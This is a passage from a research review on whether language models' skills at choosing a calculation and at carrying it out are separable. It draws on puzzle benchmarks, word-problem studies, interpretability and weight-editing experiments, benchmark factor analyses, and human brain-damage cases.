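so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the lists. Shojaee and colleagues used 25 attempts for each size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens.

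Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon fell to zero as more were added. They could solve larger puzzles than the same companies' ordinary models, but as they approached the size at which they failed completely, they wrote less working even though the puzzles were getting harder. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

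In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the tests. One objection is that answers for 13 or more disks exceed the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000. However, most models failed before nine disks, where the list takes only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models ended their answers before they had to, as when one wrote that it would stop to avoid making the list too long.

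That may account for some of the failures, but probably not most. Shojaee and colleagues report in a revised version of their paper that, with eight disks, the first mistake came around move 40 of 255. This looks more like a slip than a decision to save space.

Lawsen was also right about River Crossing. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues had scored the models as failing it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examined this puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the larger sizes. Their conclusion about this puzzle still holds, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11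 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of the 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could evidently state the general method, but the puzzle is a textbook exercise, and they may have remembered the program.

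Accuracy could collapse because of small slips even if the model understands the puzzle. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole list of moves for n disks is right with probability p^(2ⁿ − 1). For p = 0.99, this is 73 percent with five disks, 8 percent with eight and 0.003 percent with ten.

A constant rate of slips cannot be the full explanation, though, because the first slip should then come at about the same point whatever the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The randomness in how models normally pick tokens isn't the cause either, since DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly earlier when Shojaee and colleagues removed it.

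*BeyondBench* (2025) describes one example of a slip in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves with its reasoning mode off. It should then have moved the smallest disk, but it tried to put disk 5 on disk 3. It made more illegal moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

*LEAD* (2026) tests models on the Tower of Hanoi and a similar puzzle with checkers. The prompt supplies the best strategy, and the model has to write each move and the resulting position, which makes it possible to distinguish a wrong choice of move from a wrong record of the position. In one condition, the model is given only the current position and makes one move at a time. If it does well there but badly when writing the full list of moves, the difficulty lies in keeping a long procedure going.

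Whether the Tower of Hanoi results show a failure of reasoning depends on what counts as reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues include the ability to follow logical steps exactly, while Lawsen dismisses writing out the list of moves as "typing". Once a model has the method, listing 255 moves is more like doing a long multiplication than working out what follows from what. Giving models the method did not help, which suggests that their main difficulty was carrying it out. That is a weakness in a system that has to carry out long procedures without tools, but it is little evidence about whether the system can find a method or a proof.

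River Crossing is better evidence about reasoning, because the solution with three pairs is short and the model has to search for it while following the rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule after about four moves. But Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples of the puzzle in training, and they tested only models from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

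## Is choosing the calculation a separate ability from carrying it out?

Ordinary word problems make it easier than the Tower of Hanoi does to test whether a model chose the wrong steps or carried out the right ones badly. Suppose someone earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, and a model answers that she earned $9 instead of $10. The model may have set up the right expression, 12 × (50/60), and miscalculated, or set up a wrong expression and evaluated it correctly.

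Most tests of word problems mark only the final number, so they cannot distinguish these cases. If a model sets up the right expression with probability f and then evaluates it correctly with probability c, then

share of right answers = f × c

provided that a wrong expression never gives the right number by luck. A score of 60 percent could come from a model that always knows what to calculate but gets 40 percent of its sums wrong. It could equally come from a model that never miscalculates but chooses the wrong calculation 40 percent of the time.

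### Four versions of one problem

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured the two steps separately in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* They call turning a word problem into the expression to calculate "abstract formulation". Each problem came in four versions.

| Version | Question | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Weng earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | 10 |
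| Arithmetic only | What is 12 × (50/60)? | 10 |
| Formulation with numbers | The original question, but the reply must be an expression | 12 × (50/60) |
| Formulation with letters | Weng earns $x an hour and works y minutes. How much does she earn? | x × (y/60) |

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, and from SVAMP, an easier set of one-step problems. Cheng and colleagues tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

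When the models had to answer GSM8K problems without written working, they made fewer errors in choosing the calculation than in doing the arithmetic. The researchers then let them work step by step, and the table shows how many percentage points each version gained.

| Version | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 62.8 |
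| Arithmetic only | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Formulation with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| Formulation with letters | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

A chain of thought improved arithmetic by 58.7 points on average, but formulation with letters by only 6.7. It therefore seems to help on these problems mostly by improving calculation.

The models still made many mistakes in formulation. Without written working, Llama 3 8B gave the right formula for only 45.7 percent of the problems with letters, and Qwen 2.5 32B for 76.8 percent. Working step by step added just 1.3 points for the larger model, which still got more than a fifth of the formulas wrong.

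The comparison without working also favours formulation, because writing an expression is itself a kind of working. One GSM8K problem about the ages of three people has the symbolic answer (x × z + z + z/y + 9)/3. A model gets many forward passes to write that formula, but only one to write a short numerical answer such as 10, which is a single token for Llama 3. Some of the gap may come from the extra forward passes rather than from a difference in ability.

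On SVAMP, where each problem needs only one operation, even the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters often did better at arithmetic than at formulation. In one problem, Paco has 26 salty and 17 sweet cookies, eats 9 salty and 14 sweet ones, and the model has to find how many salty cookies remain. Calculating 26 − 9 is easy, but the model has to ignore the other two numbers. Whether formulation or arithmetic limits a model therefore depends on how many steps the calculation has and how hard it is to see which numbers matter.

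### The operation comes before the sum

Cheng and colleagues also looked inside three of the models, using 3,600 short problems with numbers up to 50. Many came in pairs that differed only in what happens in the story. For example, the model has to add if someone with 5 apples gets 3 more, and subtract if they give 3 away.

In Llama 3 8B, the operation became readable at the last position of the prompt around layers 13 and 14. The two numbers arrived there at layers 15 and 16, and the feed-forward blocks computed the result from about layer 18. This agrees well with Mamidanna and colleagues' earlier finding that the same model brings the numbers of a sum together near the middle of the network.

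To check that the model uses these states, the researchers applied activation patching. They ran the model on one problem that required 5 + 3 = 8 and another that required 11 − 7 = 4, and copied one layer's state from the first run into the second.

| Layer copied | What the copied state contains | Answer that became more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or 14 | The operation, but not yet the numbers | 18, which is 11 + 7 |
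| 15 or 16 | The operation and some of the numbers | 8, which is 5 + 3 |
| 18 | Everything needed for the answer | 8, almost with certainty |

The answer 18 is not correct for either problem. The model gives it only if it applies "add" from one run to the numbers from the other.

An even clearer test used a problem stated in letters, whose answer was x − y. Copying a middle-layer state from the model's run on that problem into its run on 5 + 3 changed the answer from 8 to 2. The copied state could not have contained a numerical result, because its problem had no numbers. The swap worked about as well when the two problems told unrelated stories, and it also worked with multiplication and division.

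Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B showed the same order, but at later layers. In the 7B model, the operation appeared around layers 18 to 20 and the calculation began around layers 22 and 23.

This is strong causal evidence that these models can represent which operation to perform separately from the numbers, and that they choose the operation before they calculate. But both stages happen in one network, and the second cannot work without the first. Choosing between addition and subtraction is also about the simplest kind of formulation. Llama 3 8B got only 16.5 percent of problems with two operations right, so Cheng and colleagues left it out of their analysis of those problems.

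### Changing only the numbers

These results cast doubt on a well-known argument that language models cannot reason. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used templates to make 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with new names and numbers. They gave these 5,000 problems to 25 models, which wrote out their working. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that current models were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead reproduced steps from their training data.

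Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change which calculation it needs. A model that always chose the right calculation but was unreliable at arithmetic could still do worse if the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to rule this out by keeping the new numbers in a similar range to the old ones. They also suggested that some models may have seen the original problems in training, which would make the original scores too high.

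Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. After accounting for the dependence between the 50 versions of the same problem, they found a statistically significant drop in only 8 of the 20 models.

They also found that the new problems did contain larger numbers. As a measure of how much number a problem contains, they used

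γ = the sum of log₁₀(n) over all whole numbers n written in digits

so a problem containing 44 and 58 has γ = 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.40, and every extra digit adds about 1. Once they controlled for γ, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When the models wrote Python code and a computer did the calculation, larger numbers no longer had a clear effect.

The remaining drops had more than one cause. In phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the drop persisted when Długosz and colleagues reworded the solved examples in the prompt but disappeared when the model wrote code, which suggests that arithmetic errors caused it. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the prompt made it list the given quantities before solving the problem, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. For two other models, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from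 training data.

The reanalysis weakens the general claim but does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected. Each model answered only 100 original problems, so a moderate drop could easily fail to reach statistical significance. All 20 models also have fewer than 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Another experiment in *GSM-Symbolic* is much better evidence of trouble with formulation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

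Their arithmetic was correct (88 − 5 is 83, and 44 + 58 + 83 is 185), but they chose the wrong calculation, so a calculator would not have prevented the mistake. Irrelevant remarks of this kind lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by over 65 percent for Phi-3-mini. Seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark did not help some models. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine this experiment. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

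### Sorting the errors

Comparing versions of a problem gives only indirect evidence about why a particular answer is wrong. Researchers can also read the model's working and classify the mistake, but they need a rule for answers with several mistakes. *MathDebugger* (2025), a test of how well models diagnose errors in mathematical data, classes a wrong expression as a logic error and a right expression with a wrong value as a computing error. Suppose a model writes 12 × (8 − 5) = 38 for the pencil problem, whose answer is 12 × 8 − 5 = 91. The expression is wrong, and so is its value, which should be 36. Under this rule, the answer counts as a logic error because the wrong expression came first.

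Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, automated a similar distinction. They had GPT-4o translate each wrong solution into a Python program that followed the same steps, including any faulty ones, and then ran the program. If the program gave the right answer, the model's method was sound and the error was in the arithmetic or in copying a number. If the program's answer was still wrong, they classified the error as logical. In a manual check of 200 cases, this classification was right 197 times.

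They applied the method to GSM-Ranges, a set of GSM8K problems with the numbers replaced at six levels of size. At level 1, each new number has as many digits as the original. At level 6, the new numbers are between 1 million and 10 million, although in multiplications only one factor gets larger. The table shows errors as a percentage of all answers.

| Model | Logical, level 1 | Logical, level 6 | Arithmetic or copying, level 1 | Arithmetic or copying, level 6 |
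|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If choosing a calculation and carrying it out were fully independent, larger numbers would raise only arithmetic errors. In the smaller models, they also raised logical errors, by 14 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B, even though every level required the same methods. Logical errors hardly changed in GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, so the two steps may interfere less as models improve. The figures for o3-mini come from only 100 problems per level.

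Larger numbers seem to make a small model less likely to use the correct method, even when it is still able to. With one attempt per problem, Gemma 2 2B used correct logic on 74 of 100 problems at level 1 and on 59 at level 6, where the numbers are larger. With 48 attempts per problem, it used correct logic at least once on 92 and 94 problems, respectively. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that large numbers are rare in the training data. Larger numbers also make the stories absurd, as when a dance teacher gives more than three million classes a day, and that could itself confuse a model.

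The word problem around a sum also affects whether a model gets the sum right. Shrestha and colleagues took the sums that models had got wrong inside word problems and gave them to the same models on their own. At level 2, with numbers from 100 to 1,000, Llama 3.2 3B failed again on only 127 of 1,480. This probably exaggerates the effect, because any change of wording will turn some wrong answers into right ones, and the researchers didn't retest the sums the models had got right to see how many would turn wrong. Still, an error in a sum inside a word problem doesn't show that the model can't do that sum.

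### Removing weights that arithmetic needs

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed part of a trained model and looked at which abilities got worse. They mainly wanted to stop the model from reproducing memorized text, and the damage to arithmetic was a side effect.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction. Averaged over a large amount of text, curvature is high in directions that many inputs depend on and low in directions that matter to only a few. A memorized passage may depend strongly on its own direction, but a single passage hardly affects the average.

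Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. For each matrix of weights they edited, they found the main patterns in the signals entering it, with strengths μ₁, μ₂ and so on. They also found the main patterns in the gradients at its output, which show how the loss responds to small changes there, with strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The matrix is a sum of pieces, one for each pairing of an output pattern i with an input pattern j, and

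estimated curvature of piece (i, j) = λᵢ × μⱼ

They ranked the pieces by this number, kept the highest-ranked ones until they made up 60 percent of the total, and deleted the rest. For example, if the λ values are 4 and 1 and the μ values are 3 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The total is 20, and 12 is 60 percent of that, so only the first piece is kept.

The researchers edited feed-forward weights in 3 of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. The edited model could recite only 3.4 percent of a set of passages it had previously known almost perfectly. Its scores were 95 to 106 percent of the originals on logical reasoning tests, 74 to 86 percent on factual recall, and 66 to 74 percent on arithmetic-heavy mathematics.

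Those ranges cover a selection of tests, and scores on some others fall outside them. The table gives individual scores in percent, including those after Balanced Subnet, an earlier method for removing memorized text that Merullo and colleagues used for comparison.

| Test | Original model | After curvature edit | After Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
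| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Object counting | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Formal fallacies | 54.0 | 52.0 | 45.2 |

The damage was most specific in one GSM8K problem, where the edited model chose the right calculation but got the sum wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model worked out 80 and 160 for the other two cities and added the three numbers to get 260. The edited model's text was the same until the last step, where it wrote "20 + 80 + 160 = 220".

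Merullo and colleagues say that some of the edited model's solutions differed more from the original. They did not sort the errors as Shrestha and colleagues did, so it is unclear how much of the 23-point fall on GSM8K came from arithmetic.

The logic scores also need careful interpretation. Merullo and colleagues illustrate improved Boolean reasoning with the expression "False or not (True) and False", which the original model evaluated as True and the edited model correctly evaluated as False. But the edited model's working contains two mistakes that happened to cancel out. It grouped the expression wrongly and evaluated "False or not (True)" as True. The formal fallacies test asks whether an argument is valid, so guessing would score about 50 percent. The original model scored 54 percent, so its score had little room to fall.

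### One-way and two-way dissociations

Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain damage, call this kind of pattern a dissociation. In a single dissociation, one ability is impaired but another is not. For example, Kisako and colleagues cite patients who had severe difficulty with grammar but could still do arithmetic.

A single dissociation does not establish that two abilities are separate, because one may be more fragile than the other. Suppose arithmetic and logic draw on the same general resource, but arithmetic needs 80 percent of it and logic only 50 percent. An edit that leaves 60 percent of the resource will make the model fail at arithmetic but not at logic, even though no part of the network is specific to either. Arithmetic could well be more fragile, since one wrong digit spoils an answer, while a multiple-choice question leaves more room for imprecision.

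A double dissociation adds the opposite case, in which logic is impaired and arithmetic is preserved. Changing the amount of a single shared resource can't produce both cases, so together they rule out that explanation. The two abilities could still have many parts in common.

Merullo and colleagues found only half of this. Their best evidence against the idea that arithmetic is merely harder comes from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in many subjects. After the edit, the model's mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while its computer science score went from 26.1 to 26.3 percent. Both parts have the same format and the model's initial scores on them were similar, so general difficulty cannot easily explain the contrast. The researchers can only speculate about why arithmetic depends on low-curvature weights, which could hold memorized sums or a precise mechanism that few other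 tasks use.

Balanced Subnet is only weak evidence for the opposite case. It lowered accuracy on formal fallacies by 8.8 points and on multistep arithmetic by only 2, but Boolean expressions and logical deduction barely changed. The edited model scored 45.2 percent on formal fallacies, which is worse than guessing, and it sometimes produced nonsense, so the drop may have nothing to do with logic. The same edit lowered object counting by 16.8 points, which suggests that counting and arithmetic are also separable, though this result too shows the separation in only one direction.

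Phi-2 and Gemma-2b are another possible pair, since phi-2 seemed to have trouble with arithmetic and Gemma-2b with keeping track of quantities. This pair is also incomplete, because although listing the quantities helped only Gemma-2b, writing code removed the drop in performance for both models.

A pocket calculator can do sums but can't set up a word problem, so carrying out a calculation does not require the ability to choose one. However, none of these studies shows a language model that has lost the ability to choose the calculation but still calculates as well as before. The evidence therefore supports a partial separation in language models, in which arithmetic can fail while the ability to choose the calculation survives.

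### What the circuits share

Kisako and colleagues compared circuits in five small models and found that sums and grammar use largely different connections. They also included word problems, where the overlap was considerable. In the table, a score of 1 again means performance as good as the whole network's.

| Model | Sums, using the circuit for sums | Sums, using the circuit for word problems | Word problems, using their own circuit | Word problems, using the circuit for sums |
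|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

In the two larger models, the circuit for word problems was as good at sums as the circuit for sums, but the circuit for sums could only partly handle word problems. We would expect this if solving a word problem means doing a sum plus something else.

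The something else is probably not formulation. Even the best models solved only 36.8 percent of the word problems, so their circuits may not reflect a working method. The researchers also contrasted two inputs for each word problem that differed only in their numbers, such as 16 eggs in one and 10 in the other. Because both inputs called for the same calculation, connections that work out which calculation to do would carry much the same signal in both runs, and the experiment would tend to miss them. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the story and keeping the numbers.

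Another of Kisako and colleagues' tasks comes closer to separating choosing a calculation from carrying it out. They asked models which term to calculate first in expressions such as 6 + 2 * 5, where the answer is 2 * 5. Four of the five models were almost always right. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for this task scored only 0.24 on doing sums, compared with 0.60 for the circuit for sums. Identifying the first step and calculating the result seem to rely on mostly different connections. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may handle several terms at once instead of calculating in that order.

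None of these experiments tested models on proofs, which are harder to divide into choosing a calculation and carrying it out. To prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, then rearrange their sum as 2(a + b + 1). Choosing to write the numbers this way resembles formulation and rearranging the sum resembles calculation, but the rearranging is also the step that shows the sum is even.

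## Do the abilities go together across models and in people?

Researchers look for separate mechanisms inside one model by experimenting on its circuits and weights. They have to compare many models to find out whether those that are good at arithmetic also tend to be good at counting or reasoning. The two kinds of study can give different answers, because separate mechanisms may still improve together as models get larger and train on more text.

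Suppose a model's counting score is s + u and its arithmetic score is s + v. Here s comes from scale and general training, while u and v are specific to each task and unrelated to each other or to s. If u and v vary equally across models, then

correlation between the scores = variance of s ÷ (variance of s + variance of u)

where variance measures how widely the values spread. If s has three times the variance of u, the correlation is 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75, even though the two tasks share no mechanism. Among models of similar strength, s varies much less. If its variance is only a third of u's, the correlation falls to 0.25. Comparing models of similar strength is therefore a better way to find out whether two abilities can come apart.

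### A common factor in benchmark scores

Factor analysis, a statistical method from intelligence research, estimates how much of the variation in many test scores can be explained by a few hidden quantities. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied it to 591 models and 12 tests, using scores downloaded in March 2024. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A single general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance.

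A test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. A set of questions on statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics had the highest loading, 0.96, so the factor accounts for 92 percent of its variance. Ilić and Gignac expected to find a separate factor for quantitative knowledge, but the only additional factor they found combined general knowledge and reading.

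Newer models show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors, which roughly correspond to comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. It covered only 29 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and its comprehension and reasoning factors still correlated at 0.51.

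Mathematical scores rise with other scores across a wide range of models. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since model size alone could produce much of the pattern. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Also, none of their 12 tests measured counting alone, and the mathematical ones mostly mixed calculation with reasoning.

One result suggests that mathematics may involve separate abilities. Ilić and Gignac sorted questions from one elementary mathematics test into two groups, 51 on quantitative reasoning and 41 on mathematical accomplishment. Models' scores on the two groups correlated at only 0.35, the lowest figure for any pair of tests. Scores on the mathematical accomplishment questions correlated more strongly with scores on European history questions, at 0.51. But the models averaged only 33 percent on quantitative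 reasoning and 31 percent on mathematical accomplishment, where guessing among four options would give 25 percent. Many of the models were probably too weak at both for the comparison to be informative.

### Counting capacity and tracking capacity

The best comparison of counting across models is *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, by Tianxiang Dai and Jonathan Fan. They gave 205 models increasingly long strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many items there were.

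A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. Dai and Fan don't use the first mistake, because nearly all the models gave some correct answers after it. Instead they consider every place where one could cut the record of right and wrong answers in two. Suppose a cut leaves k answers before it, of which c₁ are right, and n − k answers after it, of which c₂ are right. The shares of right answers are p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k), and the probability of the whole record under those two rates is

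p₁^c₁ × (1 − p₁)^(k − c₁) × p₂^c₂ × (1 − p₂)^(n − k − c₂)

The counting capacity is the cutoff that maximizes this value, provided that p₁ is above 0.5 and p₂ is below 0.5. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627.

Tracking capacity is a similar measure for a task with no numbers to add. Four objects start in four places, and each line of the prompt swaps two of them ("Swap the objects in B and C."). The model then has to say where one of the objects from the last swap is. Its tracking capacity is the largest number of swaps at which it still usually answers correctly.

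The table compares some models with reasoning switched off. The general index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks.

| Model | General index | Counting capacity (items) | Tracking capacity (swaps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 208 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 618 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 113 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 580 | 131 |
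| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 364 | 46 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 146.5 | 30 | None found |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have almost the same general index, but Opus counts about three times as far and tracks about 24 times as many swaps. Repeated tests of one model can differ by 20 to 30 percent, far too little to explain these gaps. The choice of symbols matters more for some models. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Still, when Dai and Fan tried 11 formats on 16 models, differences between models accounted for 77 percent of the variance and the format for 6 percent.

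Counting and general ability are loosely related. Across 103 models, counting capacity had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the general index, so models that ranked higher on one tended to rank higher on the other. Counting capacity correlated less with tests of expert knowledge (0.24) and programming (0.31).

The two can diverge widely across versions of one model. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates that the length of task the model could complete rose from 100 minutes for Claude Opus 4 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Counting capacity stayed near 600 across those versions, then dropped sharply. With reasoning off, it was 158 for Opus 4.7, 133 for Opus 4.8 and 179 for Opus 5. Counting long rows of identical letters has little practical use, so developers may not notice when a change in training damages this ability.

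Counting and tracking are only loosely connected. With reasoning off, their correlation across 22 models was 0.66, but it fell to 0.31 without the five Anthropic models, so much of the connection comes from one company's models being good at both. When 13 models could reason before answering, their tracking capacity rose by a median factor of 4.6, but their counting capacity rose by a median factor of only 1.07. GPT-5.2 went from tracking 4 swaps to tracking at least 700, but only from counting 113 items to counting 152.

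Dai and Fan's explanation is that written notes help only if the model can tie them to a place in the input. Each swap is on its own line, so a model can write down the new positions after each one. A note such as "37 so far" is less useful in a row of identical letters, because nothing distinguishes the 37th from the 38th. This fits Ait Hou and colleagues' finding that models counted the items in lists of different words almost perfectly once they wrote the words out.

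Yet counting and tracking swaps may share some internal mechanisms. In three open models, Dai and Fan replaced the internal states of the last few items in a string with states from a string of a different length, and the models often continued from the other string's count. In one of these models, Gemma 4 26B, they also replaced the states of the last line of a swap history with those from another history. Between 28 and 59 percent of the model's answers then matched the other history, compared with 13 to 39 percent after a control edit. The swap effect is modest and was tested in only one model, but it suggests that two tasks can use related internal states and still differ greatly in how much written reasoning helps.

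### Does practice at one task help with another?

Training is a more direct test than correlation, because researchers can change one ability and see whether another changes. But arithmetic practice could raise a model's word-problem scores without improving its reasoning. If the model chooses the right calculation 60 percent of the time, practice that raises its accuracy in carrying out calculations from 70 to 90 percent would raise its score from 42 to 54 percent, even if it got no better at choosing the calculation.

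A better test would sort the errors by type before and after the practice, as Shrestha and colleagues did for problems with larger numbers. If practice in sums also reduced logical errors, that would be evidence that it helps models choose the right calculation. The effect could still be indirect, because larger numbers made small models choose worse methods. A model that handles numbers more easily might therefore choose better methods without having learned anything new about word problems.

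Kisako and colleagues cite research suggesting that training on a lot of arithmetic or code can substantially change what a model is good at. Such data can also teach other things, such as how to follow a procedure, so if the model improves at other tasks, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practising arithmetic.

Experiments on narrower tasks suggest that transfer depends on how much the tasks have in common. Quirke and colleagues' small network reused parts of an addition algorithm for subtraction, which needs many of the same steps. But Xu and Ma found that models with extra mathematical training were no better at letter tasks, and training Llama 3 to count one letter made it worse at counting the different letters in a word. These experiments used different models and kinds of training, so they don't establish a general rule, but they are evidence against the idea that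 any mathematical training improves a single number ability.

### Patients who can calculate without grammar

Human abilities correlate too, though less strongly than those of models. Ilić and Gignac cite average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 between cognitive tests, and a general factor that accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance. So a person who calculates well is somewhat more likely than average to reason well, but brain damage can remove one ability and leave another.

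Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain and severe aphasia, a loss of language. The men understood many single words but could not reliably match "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" to the right pictures. The researchers gave them problems written in digits that also depend on structure, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59. They could use pencil and paper but not a calculator.

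| Task | Maximum | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reversible sentences (guessing scores 50) | 100 | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Addition | 20 | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction | 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division | 20 | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Subtraction in both orders | 40 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Expressions with brackets | 64 | 45 | 52 | 43 |

Some problems had brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2), where working from left to right gives 24 instead of 6. The three men made 19, 12 and 21 mistakes on these problems, but only 4, 1 and 2 of them came from working from left to right, so the men could evidently still follow the structure of the expressions. All three could also count out the right number of counters when they saw a number in digits.

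This is strong evidence that an adult can calculate without being able to use grammar, but weaker evidence that the brain has separate mechanisms for the two. Varley and colleagues offer two explanations. Language and mathematics may each have their own mechanism for handling structure, or they may share one that the damage has cut off from language. They also allow that children may need language to learn mathematics.

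The three men are not typical of people with aphasia. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* notes that earlier studies consistently found the worst number difficulties in people with global aphasia, the most severe form. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* describes substantial difficulties with numbers in a high proportion of people with aphasia. This pattern is compatible with the three men's results, because a large stroke can damage two separate mechanisms that lie close together. Abilities that usually fail together may therefore still be separable, and a few carefully tested exceptions are enough to show that they are.

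### Patients who lost number facts but kept algebra

Other patients provide more direct evidence about calculation and reasoning. *Impaired Arithmetic Facts But Intact Conceptual Knowledge* (Hittmair-Delazer, Sailer and Benke, 1995) describes a young, highly educated man who had severe trouble with basic arithmetic, including problems such as 2 + 3, which he could not solve, after a bone marrow transplant, radiation and chemotherapy. But he could still process algebraic expressions, he understood complex word problems very well, and he knew the principles of arithmetic.

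This resembles the model that Merullo and colleagues edited, which set up the sheep problem correctly and then got the sum wrong. The patient is a clearer case. He failed at very simple sums but succeeded at harder tasks, so general difficulty can't explain the difference.

Studies of people also provide evidence in the other direction, which research on language models still lacks. The review *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* cites double dissociations between knowing number facts or procedures and understanding the concepts behind them. It also describes a person with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys knowledge of meanings, who had lost many arithmetic facts but was outstanding at number Sudoku.

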